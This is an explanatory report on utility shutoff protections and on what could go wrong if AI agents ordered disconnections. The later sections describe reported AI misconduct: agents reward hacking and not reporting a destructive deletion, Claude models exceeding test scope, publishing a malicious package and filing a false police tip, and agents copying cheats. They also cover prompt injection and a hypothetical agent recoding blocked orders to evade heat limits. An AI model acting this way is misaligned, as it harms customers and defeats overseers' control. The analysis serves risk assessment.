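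Customers of private companies don't have this constitutional protection. In 1971 Metropolitan Edison, a private utility in Pennsylvania, cut off Catherine Jackson's electricity, and she sued because she had received no notice or hearing. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974) the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three. The Fourteenth Amendment restrains governments, and the Court held that heavy regulation, and even a monopoly, did not make the company's decision the state's. Pennsylvania's regulator had accepted terms of service that allowed such cuts, but it had not ordered this one.

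Private companies serve most American electricity customers, so most people's protection comes from state law. Cooperatives, which their customers own, are generally treated as private too, and in many states the regulator has little power over them. A cooperative's customers may therefore be protected by neither the Constitution nor a state commission.

### Federal standards and state rules

Congress tried to fill part of this gap in 1978, the same year as *Craft*, with the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, which contains a model standard for cutting off electricity. Under the standard, a utility gives customers reasonable notice, tells them their rights and lets them dispute the reasons. When the state regulator judges that a cut would be especially dangerous to health, the utility may not cut off customers who show they can't pay, or can pay only in instalments. The procedures must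 also make reasonable provision for elderly and disabled people.

Congress required state regulators, and the larger utilities they do not regulate, to consider this standard, but did not require them to adopt it. State rules now cover similar topics but differ widely in what they require.

Most states require written notice before a shutoff, often 10 to 15 days ahead. Ohio requires 14 days, plus 10 more in winter. If a doctor or nurse certifies that losing power would endanger somebody in the home, the utility usually has to wait, typically for 30 days. In Ohio the customer can renew this medical certificate, but only up to 90 days in any 12 months. Protection can also depend on a payment plan. Minnesota protects a household's heating from October to April if the household agrees to a plan and keeps to it.

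Weather-related limits on cutoffs can depend on the date, the temperature or an official warning. In Pennsylvania, companies need the regulator's permission from December to March to cut off households with incomes below 250% of the federal poverty level. Texas bars cutoffs in a county when the National Weather Service has a heat advisory in force there or issued one in the previous two days.

In September 2018, Arizona Public Service cut off power to Stephanie Pullman, who was 72 and owed $51, on a day when it was 107 degrees Fahrenheit. She died in her home. After her death, Arizona began requiring its regulated electric companies to stop cutoffs for unpaid bills either from 1 June to 15 October or whenever the forecast is above 95 degrees. The calendar rule needs no forecast and is harder to get wrong, but it allows cutoffs on a hot day in May.

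### California's caps

California limits how many households a company may cut off, as well as which ones. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Phase I Decision Adopting Rules and Policy Changes* (2020) set annual caps for the state's four big private energy companies, starting from the share of residential customers each had cut off in 2017. Southern California Edison's cap fell in steps from 8% to 4%, and PG&E's from 4% to 3.5%. The cap is 3% for San Diego Gas & Electric and 2% for Southern California Gas, which sells only gas. AEP's latest disconnection rate in Ohio was nearly four times the highest current cap.

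Before cutting off any household, the company must offer a 12-month payment plan, and it can't disconnect a customer who keeps up with the plan and current bills. It also has to wait if a payment from the federal energy assistance programme is pending. It can't cut off customers who qualify for extra low-cost energy on medical grounds, as long as they agree to a 12-month plan. The CPUC also banned deposits and reconnection fees.

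Under one of these rules, a company that has a discussion with a customer before cutting them off must ask whether they would like to hear about discounts and other help. It doesn't have to ask every household. The CPUC wrote this rule with call-centre staff in mind. If a conversation with an AI agent also counts as a discussion, a company that replaced a web page with an agent would take on a new duty to ask the question in every such conversation.

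The caps are temporary and were due to expire at the end of 2024. That November, an interim decision kept them in place until the California Public Utilities Commission could issue a final one. The Commission promised the final decision by July 2025 but had still not issued it a year later. Its *Decision Extending the Arrearage Management Payment Plan Program Until February 1, 2027* (2026), issued in August, extended a program that forgives old debt for low-income customers who pay on time, but left the rest of the case open.

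The caps are disputed because unpaid bills have grown so much. The four companies' residential customers owed $418.5 million in October 2018 and over $2.5 billion in April 2023, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Assigned Commissioner's Ruling Setting Workshop and Ordering Comments* (2026). The companies argue that the caps weaken the incentive to pay and leave other customers to cover the debt. Consumer groups consider the caps essential protection for vulnerable households. Pandemic rules and steep price rises also pushed up debts in those years, so the totals can't show how much the caps contributed. Since November 2023, with the caps in force, the total has stayed between about $1.7 billion and $2 billion, which is some evidence that the caps don't make debt grow without limit.

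If the CPUC raised the caps, the companies would have to decide how many more customers to cut off each month and which ones to cut off first. By February 2026 they had not explained how they would make either decision. At a December 2024 workshop, though, they said they start with the oldest debts. The state's ratepayer advocates objected that an old debt can be a sign of hardship.

The California Public Utilities Commission has also asked whether a higher cap should come with a "circuit breaker", a condition that would pause or reverse the increase. One suggested trigger is the number of customers still without power 24 hours after a cut. No such mechanism exists yet. The commission checks the cap monthly, and enforcement staff can issue citations to a company that exceeds it. A monthly check wouldn't by itself prevent a company from making most of a month's cuts in one morning.

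A separate rule bars a utility from cutting off more than 30% of the customers in any ZIP code. In a ZIP code with three customers, cutting off one would be 33%, so the rule bans all cutoffs there. The CPUC has asked whether to drop the rule for ZIP codes with fewer than 100 customers and, if so, how to prevent clusters of cutoffs in small, vulnerable communities.

### Heat thresholds

From 2020, the companies could not cut off a household for debt when they forecast temperatures above 100 degrees Fahrenheit or below 32 within the next 72 hours. Each company could use its own forecasts. In August 2024, during a run of heat waves, The Utility Reform Network asked the CPUC to lower the 100-degree limit, arguing that it was too high and ignored local climates.

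The CPUC's staff later cited the example of San Luis Obispo County, where extreme heat begins at 85 degrees in coastal Morro Bay and at 103.3 in inland Paso Robles. In 41 of California's 58 counties, extreme heat begins below 100 degrees.

In June 2025 the CPUC gave the companies six months to propose lower thresholds and until 1 May 2026 to put them into effect. They missed that deadline. They had proposed stopping shutoffs at level 3 of CalHeatScore, a state index that rates the heat risk in each ZIP code from 0 to 4. They would have kept the 100-degree limit until the index was ready and whenever it was unavailable.

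The California Public Utilities Commission rejected most of this on 16 July in *Resolution E-5468* (2026). The vote was four to none, with one commissioner recused, according to the commission's *Results of Commission Meeting* (2026). The limit for electric companies immediately fell to 90 degrees. Within six months they must switch to level 2 of the index and keep 90 degrees as the fallback.

The index compares the expected number of heat-related emergency visits with the number in normal weather. Level 2 means 33% to 66% more visits, and level 3 means 67% to 100% more. In one sample ZIP code, level 3 starts at a "feels like" temperature of about 98 degrees, so the companies' plan would have changed little there. The companies objected that level 2 would stop disconnections too often and add to unpaid debts without a matching health benefit. The CPUC rejected this argument but ordered them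 to report annually for three years on how the new limit affects debts.

Edison had estimated that using a different heat index would have spared only 3% of the customers it cut off during the August 2024 heat wave, but cutoffs during heat waves are the most likely to kill someone.

The resolution's limits apply only to electricity. A gas company must suspend shutoffs in cold weather but not in hot weather, which makes sense because few homes use gas for cooling.

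A weather limit is mostly an ideal rule for software, but it depends on matching each home to the right forecast. PG&E's system sets its limits by city, and San Diego Gas & Electric's by its own sub-areas, so both have to convert to ZIP codes. The forecast also has to be checked when the disconnection command goes out, because it may have changed since somebody drew up the morning's list. The rule itself changed overnight, so an agent that had learned the 100-degree limit from old manuals or past decisions would have been wrong on 17 July.

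The limit also doesn't protect households whose power is already off. A company may cut off a customer on a Monday when the forecast is 88 degrees and leave the power off through a heat wave the following week. In 2025 the CPUC considered making companies contact recently disconnected customers before dangerous heat and offer to reconnect them, but decided against it. Edison had argued that finding and contacting these customers could take longer than it takes most of them to get reconnected.

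### Getting the power back

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Addressing Requirements of Senate Bill 1142 and Extreme Heat Disconnections Protections* (2025) sets deadlines for restoring service. A company has 24 hours if it can reconnect the home remotely and one business day if it has to send somebody. Both periods start when the company receives the payment or issues the order to reconnect, whichever comes first. PG&E wanted an exemption for customers who pay without telling it, and the commission refused.

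Companies may take longer to reconnect a customer if doing so would endanger people, if weather makes the site unsafe or inaccessible, if a person or animal there keeps workers out, or if something unforeseeable makes the site unsafe or inaccessible. The CPUC recognised that a company might use the last exception to hide poor performance, so it requires companies to report the number of late reconnections each month and the reason for each. It declined to set an automatic $1,000 penalty for every missed deadline.

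Edison makes about 98% of its reconnections remotely. For those, 24 hours is a generous limit, as Middle Tennessee Electric's automatic reconnections show.

The first time a company cuts off a household under the 2025 rules, it must reconnect the household as soon as the customer joins a payment plan, without asking for money up front. If the customer then misses payments and loses service again within three months, the company must restore it once the customer pays what came due under the plan. After that, the company sets its own terms. The companies feared endlessly repeated cuts and reconnections, while consumer groups wanted a low cap on the first payment.

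"Ability to pay" was harder to settle. Consumer groups defined it as being able to pay the full bill each month without giving up other essentials. Measuring this would require data on income, illness and family circumstances that companies don't have and customers may not want to share. For now, the CPUC uses eligibility for two discount programmes as a proxy. It encourages companies to consider hardship and serious illness when a customer mentions them, but rejected a request to require this after PG&E said it would mean intrusive questioning.

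Leaving such decisions to the companies' staff also has a drawback. The Utility Reform Network says calls to its hotline indicate that customers who speak little English, or don't know how the system works, get worse terms. An automated rule might treat customers more equally, but it would not account for an illness that a good call handler would ask about.

California law adds a protection similar to the one in *Craft*, and it covers private companies. According to the California Legislature, an electricity, gas or water company may not cut off a home for debt while it is investigating the customer's dispute or during an agreed extension of time to pay. A public water system with more than 200 connections must also wait until a payment is at least 60 days late before cutting off service, according to a separate legislative digest.

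### Europe and Australia

Directive 2024/1711, which amended the European Union's electricity market rules in 2024, requires member states to fully protect vulnerable customers and those in energy poverty from disconnection, either by banning disconnections or by "other equivalent actions". Member states had until January 2025 to write this into national law. Each country decides who counts as vulnerable, so a household protected in one country might lose power in another.

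The directive also bars suppliers from cutting off a customer over a matter covered by an open complaint or an out-of-court settlement procedure. This rule is broader than *Craft* because it covers private suppliers as well as public ones. Countries may take steps against customers who complain only to gain time.

Some countries require suppliers to reduce a customer's supply before cutting it off. In France, a decree of February 2023 generally requires suppliers to leave an indebted household with at least one kilovolt-ampere for 60 days before a full cut. That is roughly enough for lights, a refrigerator and a phone charger, but not for electric heating. A smart meter can enforce this limit remotely. Limiting a household's supply is still targeted service denial, but a mistaken limit would do less harm than a mistaken cut and leave time to correct it.

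Under Australia's National Energy Retail Rules, which apply in South Australia and most of the eastern states (Victoria has its own rules), customers who depend on medical equipment are protected from disconnection before they provide medical proof. A customer only has to tell the retailer or the network company that somebody in the home needs life-support equipment. The company must then register the address, and it may not cut off the supply from the date the customer needs the equipment. The customer has at least 50 business days to provide medical confirmation, with reminders and a possible extension, before the company can begin to remove the protection. The network company must also give at least four business days' written notice of planned interruptions.

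The list of life-support equipment includes ventilators and home dialysis machines, and a doctor can certify others. Anybody can falsely claim to need life support and delay a cutoff for months. That leaves some electricity unpaid for, but wrongly doubting a true claim might lead to a death.

The Australian rules also forbid most disconnections for debt on Fridays, at weekends, before 8 a.m. or after 3 p.m., and from 20 to 31 December. These limits give the customer some office hours to fix a mistake. The limits date from when workers made the disconnections, but they may matter more now that a program could make one at any hour.

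### Reasons other than debt

Most of these protections apply only to shutoffs for unpaid bills. Utilities may also cut off a customer for safety, for example because of a gas leak or dangerous wiring, and state rules generally let them do it without notice, since waiting ten days could kill people. Utilities often have to give little or no notice for theft or tampering. They may also cut off a customer who refuses access to the meter, or when a court or public authority orders it. LAist's *California restricts utility shutoffs as dangerous heat ripples across state* reports that the new heat limits cover only shutoffs for unpaid bills, so they don't stop wildfire shutoffs or other emergency cuts.

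A work order usually records the reason for a cutoff as a code, and that code determines which checks apply. If a clerk or an AI agent recorded suspected tampering for what was really an overdue bill, the customer could lose the payment plan, the weather limit and much of the notice period. Software can confirm that an order has a reason code, but checking whether the code is correct requires evidence from the home.

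Cuts ordered by public authorities are rarer. In August 2020 the mayor of Los Angeles, Eric Garcetti, announced that the city would shut off water and power at properties that repeatedly held large parties in breach of its pandemic rules. The police would give notice and then ask the city's utility to act within 48 hours. On 19 August Garcetti authorised a cut at a Hollywood Hills house rented by several TikTok stars, saying the occupants had ignored warnings. Later that month the city attorney brought criminal charges against two of them.

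Los Angeles had a plausible public health reason and gave warnings, but the cut came before any court had considered the case, and it would have affected everyone in the house, including people who had not invited the guests. California's Supreme Court ruled on a similar problem in 1966, in *Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission*, after police had a phone company disconnect a customer they suspected of taking illegal bets. It held that police must first convince an impartial tribunal that they have probable cause, much as they would for a search warrant, and that the customer must have a prompt chance to challenge the cut afterwards. *Sokol* concerned telephones, but the same reasoning could apply to electricity.

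In January 2015, Bangladesh's government used a power cut against the opposition leader, Khaleda Zia, who was staying in her Dhaka office during a transport blockade that her party had called. A minister threatened to cut off her utilities if she didn't end the blockade. In the early hours of 31 January, a worker from the local electricity company disconnected the building with police present. The neighbours kept their power, but hers did not return until that night, about 19 hours later.

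That cut required a worker to visit the building with a police escort, so witnesses could describe it to reporters within hours. A remote command to one meter would have left only an entry in the utility's records, and officials could have blamed the outage on a fault.

### What software can check

Many of the duties above require only simple comparisons, which a program can make more reliably than a busy clerk. Others depend on facts that may not be in any database.

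| Duty | What a program can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The date of each notice and the days since | Whether the customer received and understood it |
| Weather | The forecast for the address when the command goes out | A wrong address or an outdated limit |
| Payment plan | Whether the utility offered one, and whether payments are on time | Whether the customer can afford it |
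| Medical protection | A flag on the account and the date it expires | An illness that nobody has reported |
| Annual cap | The number of cuts so far | Whether the right households are on the list |
| Disputed bill | An open complaint on file | A complaint that staff never recorded, and who is right |
| Safety or theft | The reason code on the order | Whether the facts support it |

The most dangerous gap in these protections is illness the utility doesn't know about. People don't register because they haven't heard of the scheme, don't want the company to know, or only recently fell ill. California's list for extra low-cost energy requires a form from a medical professional, so a patient just home from hospital may not be on it. In Australia a phone call is enough, but somebody has to recognise what the caller means. A remark such as "My husband sleeps with an oxygen machine" should trigger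 registration even if the caller rang about something else.

A utility could use a language model to search old call transcripts for signs of medical need before cutting anyone off, and language models may be rather good at this. A false match delays a cutoff, which is much less harmful than missing a customer who has a medical need. A model that could add protections but never remove them would therefore carry little risk for the customer, though it would still miss everyone who has never called.

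Disputes are harder, because someone has to decide who is right. The Crafts' second account had its own meters and an unpaid balance, and the utility had sent the notices. A program that checked the record and its dates against the rules would have approved all five cuts. To correct the mistake, it would have needed to find out why one family in one house had two accounts, and it would have needed the power to cancel one of them.

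## What could go wrong if an AI agent could order cuts?

An agent with access to the meters could cut off the wrong household for five reasons. The data could be wrong, or the utility could give the agent a bad goal. The agent could work around a restriction to finish its task. An outsider could take over the system or feed it false instructions, and the people in charge could use it against customers they had chosen. Staff already make most of these kinds of mistakes, and managers already abuse their power. With an agent, more homes could lose power before anybody notices, and fewer people would have to go along with a bad order.

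The number of wrong cuts is roughly the rate of cutting multiplied by the time it takes to spot the problem. If a utility needs three hours to see a pattern in the complaints, a worker with a wrong list who disconnects four homes an hour will have cut off 12 by then, while software that sends 2,000 commands an hour will have cut off 6,000. Clerks also differ, so one clerk's misreading of a rule usually affects only that clerk's cases, whereas copies of the same agent with the same instructions would tend to misread it in every office.

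AI companies and researchers published a good deal in 2026 about agents that misbehave. None of the studies described below tested an agent on a utility's disconnection system, so they are a better guide to the kinds of failure a utility should expect than to how often each would happen.

### A missing medical flag

Suppose a woman registers her husband's ventilator by phone, and the utility later moves its accounts to a new billing system. The old system stored medical flags without an expiry date, and the new one treats a blank date as expired. The household falls two months behind on its bills. The agent looks for a valid flag, finds none, confirms that the notices went out and sends the disconnect command. The meter signals that its switch has opened, and the agent marks the job as done.

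A clerk looking at the same screen could easily have made the same cut, but might have remembered the phone call or wondered why so many medical customers had lost their flags in one week. The agent would repeat the mistake for every customer with a blank date unless somebody had told it to look for such patterns.

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. When a claim didn't match an employer's wage records, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer checked. People who didn't answer in time could lose their benefits and owe heavy penalties. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these decisions and found that about 93% were wrong. MiDAS followed fixed rules and was much simpler than an AI agent, so a utility could make the same mistake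 without advanced AI.

A second program that checks the agent won't catch an error in a record they both read. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026), a paper on safety checks for agents that manage local grids, reviews earlier tests of such checks, none of which corrupted the evidence that the agent and its checker both relied on. A checker that looked up the ventilator in the new billing system would also find no valid flag and approve the cut.

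### A goal that rewards the wrong cuts

Suppose a utility tells an agent to recover as much overdue money as it can this month. If customer *i* owes dᵢ and has a probability rᵢ of paying within a few days of losing power, the agent does best by cutting off the customers with the highest rᵢdᵢ first. Two households owe $300 each. One belongs to a man who works away during the week and has a 40% chance of paying quickly, so cutting him off brings in an expected $120. The other keeps insulin in the refrigerator, so it would borrow the money from a relative by evening. It has a 90% chance of paying quickly, which brings in an expected $270, so the agent cuts it off first.

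An agent could single out sick people without being told to. It would learn from past accounts which customers pay soonest after a cut, and some of them pay soonest because they can least do without power. A rule that protects registered medical customers would leave the unregistered ones at the top of the list. To avoid this, the utility would have to estimate the expected harm of each cut, hᵢ, which billing systems don't record, and allow a cut only where rᵢdᵢ is greater than hᵢ.

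The agent might also improve its figures without improving anything else. It could move customers onto payment plans they can't afford, which would take their debts off this month's overdue list but lead to a cut next month. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is measured.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte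 file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

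The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

The choice of model matters a lot. But Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't judge how closely the items resemble debt collection. If the best rate in the table carried over to debt collection, an agent that handled 10,000 overdue accounts a month, one per run, would cheat on about 80 of them. If it handled all the accounts in a single run, it would probably not cheat that month, but one bad run could affect every account.

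### Getting around a restriction

Suppose California's heat limit is in force and the meter-control software rejects an order to cut off a household for debt. An agent with the account still on its list might find that orders coded as suspected tampering go through, and resend the order with that code. In Britain, before the regulator tightened the rules, an agent could have switched the meter to prepayment and let the credit run out. The agent might describe either step as solving a technical problem.

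A clerk could do this too, but would probably know it was wrong and might worry about getting caught. An agent could try dozens of routes in a few minutes, and once it found one that worked, it could use it on every blocked account.

The best-documented examples come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Each was told it had no internet access, but because of a configuration mistake it did. The four incidents involved seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic searched some 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as serious.

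In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository where most Python users get their software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

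Anthropic calls the two underlying problems recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. A disconnection agent with the same tendencies might treat an ambiguous medical note as out of date because that let it close the case. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs would also have missed the incident, because it read the model's written reasoning and accepted the explanation that the environment was simulated.

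In a simpler mistake, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. The model had identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems. The Memphis utility had accounts for a Willie S. Craft and a Willie C. Craft at one address. In such a case, an agent that treated access to an account as permission to act on it could easily cut off the wrong customer.

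All of this happened in hacking tests, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and found no attempt to hide it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but 30% is still far too high for software that could turn off somebody's heating.

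The misconfiguration doesn't explain everything, because similar behaviour appeared in a test where the model was deliberately given internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Mythos 5 on a similar puzzle 43 times. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of those runs and affected real people and organisations. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that in separate tests by the institute, all five leading models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most did not admit it when asked. A utility investigating a strange cut therefore could not rely on the agent's own account.

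The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) are milder but closer to office work. Some Claude models got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and others submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic had asked one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model filled in the police tip form as a witness who had seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).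 Similarly, a utility that told its agent never to disconnect a medical customer would also have to prohibit switching that customer to prepayment.

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact, and the facts seem to support that. The police system marked the tip as spam. Claude agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department form, and the department processed none of them (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*). In both cases, people or filters stood between the form and any consequence, but a disconnect command has no such safeguard once the meter accepts it.

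People who use agents at work report similar problems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents from public posts. A language model labelled 17.2% of them as destructive actions and 6.6% as unauthorised access, and rated 121 as severe. Nobody verified the reports or knows how many uneventful runs there were, so the reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but they are some evidence that agents cause trouble outside artificial tests.

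### When agents copy each other

A large utility would probably run many agents at once, with a shared record of who had done what. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested such groups in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test. The instructions forbade cheating to pass the test, and an honest agent could either fail it or report the fault.

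When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing a teammate's work. Vaid traced most of that difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once an agent had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, it cheated 94% of the time, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

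An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. Vaid also built networks in which each of 256 agents could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents gave warnings, the share of cheats after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

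Suppose several AI collections agents share a log of completed orders, and one of them records a slow payer as a suspected thief. The meter cuts the power because the meter-control software doesn't check reasons, and the order is logged as completed. To the other agents, that could look much like Vaid's accepted cheats, and they might start using the theft code too. Clerks also pick up bad habits from colleagues, but more slowly than agents, which could do so within a few rounds of messages.

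Vaid's experiments, though, used only programming problems with one faulty test each, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a rival model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

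### What carries over to a billing office

Like the agents in these tests, a disconnection agent would have a goal, an obstacle and tools that could get past it. Its rate of cheating could be quite different, since billing work is more routine than hacking, the rules are easier to state, and a utility could choose a model that rarely cheats. But the agent would meet obstacles every day, because the rules that protect customers get in the way of collecting debts.

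It's also unclear whether agents behave better when more is at stake. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a warning that they may not. A model that deletes a colleague's file might take more care with a ventilator, but the incidents at Anthropic suggest that this depends on the model recognising what is at stake. A disconnection agent would see only an account number, a balance and a code.

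The test closest to a utility is still the one on the Greek digital twin, where the model acted without approval after Mylonas and colleagues removed the software around it. That result is the strongest reason to expect that a capable, well-meaning agent wouldn't ask for approval on its own.

### Outsiders and the off switch

Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, of Cambridge University, warned about remote switches in electricity meters in *Who Controls the Off Switch?* (2010). Without these switches, an attacker who wanted to black out a country had to attack its power plants, lines or substations, which are fairly few and increasingly well defended. With a switch in every meter, an attacker who gained control of the commands or the meters' software could turn off millions of homes directly. Anderson and Fuloria compared the effect to a nuclear strike, because almost everything else stops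 soon after the electricity does. They were concerned about hostile governments, terrorists and militant campaigners.

Attackers have since caused blackouts, though they did it through substations. On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the controls of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened breakers at about 30 substations. Around 225,000 customers lost power for one to six hours. The attackers also flooded a call centre with calls, making it hard for customers to report the outage. A year later, another attack cut off part of Kyiv for about an hour, this time with software that could operate the breakers itself.

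On 29 December 2025, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar sites in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Poland's national cybersecurity team reported that the heat stayed on and the wind and solar sites kept generating, but the grid companies could no longer monitor or control them remotely. Poland avoided a blackout. Attackers have shown the motive and ability to get inside control systems, but nobody appears to have blacked out a city through its household meters yet, as Anderson and Fuloria warned could happen.

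Restoring power would have taken longer if the attackers had used household meters. Ukrainian crews restored it quickly because they could drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand. If a utility lost remote control of 225,000 meters that were switched off, its crews would have to visit the homes. Middle Tennessee Electric's crews used to make 2,900 trips a month, and at that rate the visits would take six and a half years. A utility would borrow crews from its neighbours, but those neighbours might have the same problem. Switching off hundreds of thousands of homes at once could also destabilise the grid for everybody else, much as the sudden loss of several data centres could.

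An AI agent that could order cuts would give attackers another way to cut off customers, because they could mislead the agent instead of taking control of the meters themselves. *TwinGridShield* (2026), a paper on authorising the actions of grid agents, points out that an agent's input mixes trusted instructions with untrusted text. A billing agent has to read emails, complaints and notes from strangers. An abusive ex-partner could write in, claim to be the account holder and ask the utility to end service because the family has moved out. A clerk can fall for this too, but a message that misleads one copy of an agent will probably mislead the others, so an attacker could send it for 10,000 addresses.

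Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to make models break their rules. In its contest of November 2026, the most resistant of 24 models failed on 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant on 11.4%. If each attempt fails independently with probability 1 − b, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ.

If an attacker has a 0.3% chance of getting an AI agent to order a cut in one conversation, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is about 95%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a utility ought to notice a thousand strange messages from one sender. Even so, a success rate this low isn't negligible for a system that anyone can write to.

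*Agreement Is Not Assurance* cites a test in which attackers held hostile conversations over several turns with teams of AI operators in a simulated nuclear control room, causing them to lose critical safety functions. Running a plant is a harder job than billing, but the attackers caused these failures just by talking to the agents.

### People in charge

Officials have used power cuts as punishment. When Bangladesh's government cut power to Khaleda Zia's office in 2015, a worker had to go there with a police escort. Each person involved in such a cut could refuse, delay or tell a reporter. With an agent, a manager could cause a cut just by entering an address or changing a setting. Suppose the manager adds a list of 400 "priority accounts" to the collection rules without explaining that they belong to people who signed a petition. Some of these customers owe money, as some of any 400 customers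 would. The agent cuts them off first and follows every rule about notice and heat, so each cut looks lawful on its own.

A human clerk might recognise the names, but an agent would see account numbers, and even a model trained to refuse harmful requests can't refuse a purpose it doesn't know about. The agent could also help find a pretext by searching years of records on every target for an old debt or a missed form. A few dozen chosen customers would be hard to spot at a company that disconnects as many as Public Service Company of Oklahoma does.

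The 2026 studies are of little help here. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue its attack when clues showed that nobody had authorised it. That is reassuring about an agent acting on its own mistaken assumptions, but it doesn't protect against a manager, whose orders would count as authorisation.

### Why software might make fewer mistakes

The strongest argument for letting an AI agent order cuts is that people are bad at applying the same rule thousands of times, as the staff errors in Britain's prepayment review showed. Software doesn't get tired, and it doesn't give better terms to customers who speak good English unless that difference is built into its data.

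Research on other kinds of decision supports this up to a point. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies comparing professionals' judgements, mostly in medicine and psychology, with predictions from a formula. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and people did clearly better in only a small minority of the studies. But in these studies somebody had already collected the facts, whereas a worker at the door sometimes discovers a new one.

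No published study seems to compare wrong disconnections by staff and by software. A utility could make the comparison cheaply by running an agent alongside its clerks for a year, without giving it access to the switches, and counting how many protected customers each failed to identify. It should record the number missed on the worst day as well as the daily average.

A program that wrongly cuts off fewer customers on average than staff do could still cut off far more of them at once. Suppose 1,000 protected customers reach the disconnection queue each year. Staff who overlook one protection flag in a hundred would wrongly cut off about 10 of them, spread over the year. Now suppose a program reads the flags perfectly, except that each year there's a 0.1% chance of a fault that hides all of them. It would wrongly cut off one customer a year on average, but the number would be zero in almost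 every year and 1,000 in a year with the fault, possibly all in one morning. A regulator who counted only average errors would choose the program, and might well be right, but the utility would also need a plan for restoring service to 1,000 protected customers at once.

The argument also works better for fixed rules than for agents, which may treat the same flag differently from one case to the next. But an agent can read things that no rule anticipated, such as a daughter's email saying that her father has just come home from hospital.

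## Which AI rules apply to utilities, and what do they miss?

Ordinary disconnection rules apply to AI agents as well as clerks, and lawmakers and regulators have begun to write rules for AI itself. Several of these new rules mention electricity, gas or water, but they mainly cover AI that could make the supply fail. A home can be wrongly disconnected while the meter, the network and the software all work as designed.

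In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) conclude that few guardrails have emerged for AI's most acute risks, which matter most in critical infrastructure. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving people fewer chances to step in. As an example of what could go wrong, they describe a utility's control system failing and leaving people without power or water.

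A smaller example is a harder test of the rules. Suppose an electricity supplier gives an AI agent access to customer accounts and meters. The agent finds a household that is 45 days overdue, confirms that the notices went out, judges that the customer is unlikely to pay, and sends the disconnect command. No employee looks at the case. Someone in the home uses an oxygen machine that the supplier doesn't know about.

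### Is a debt cut high-risk in Europe?

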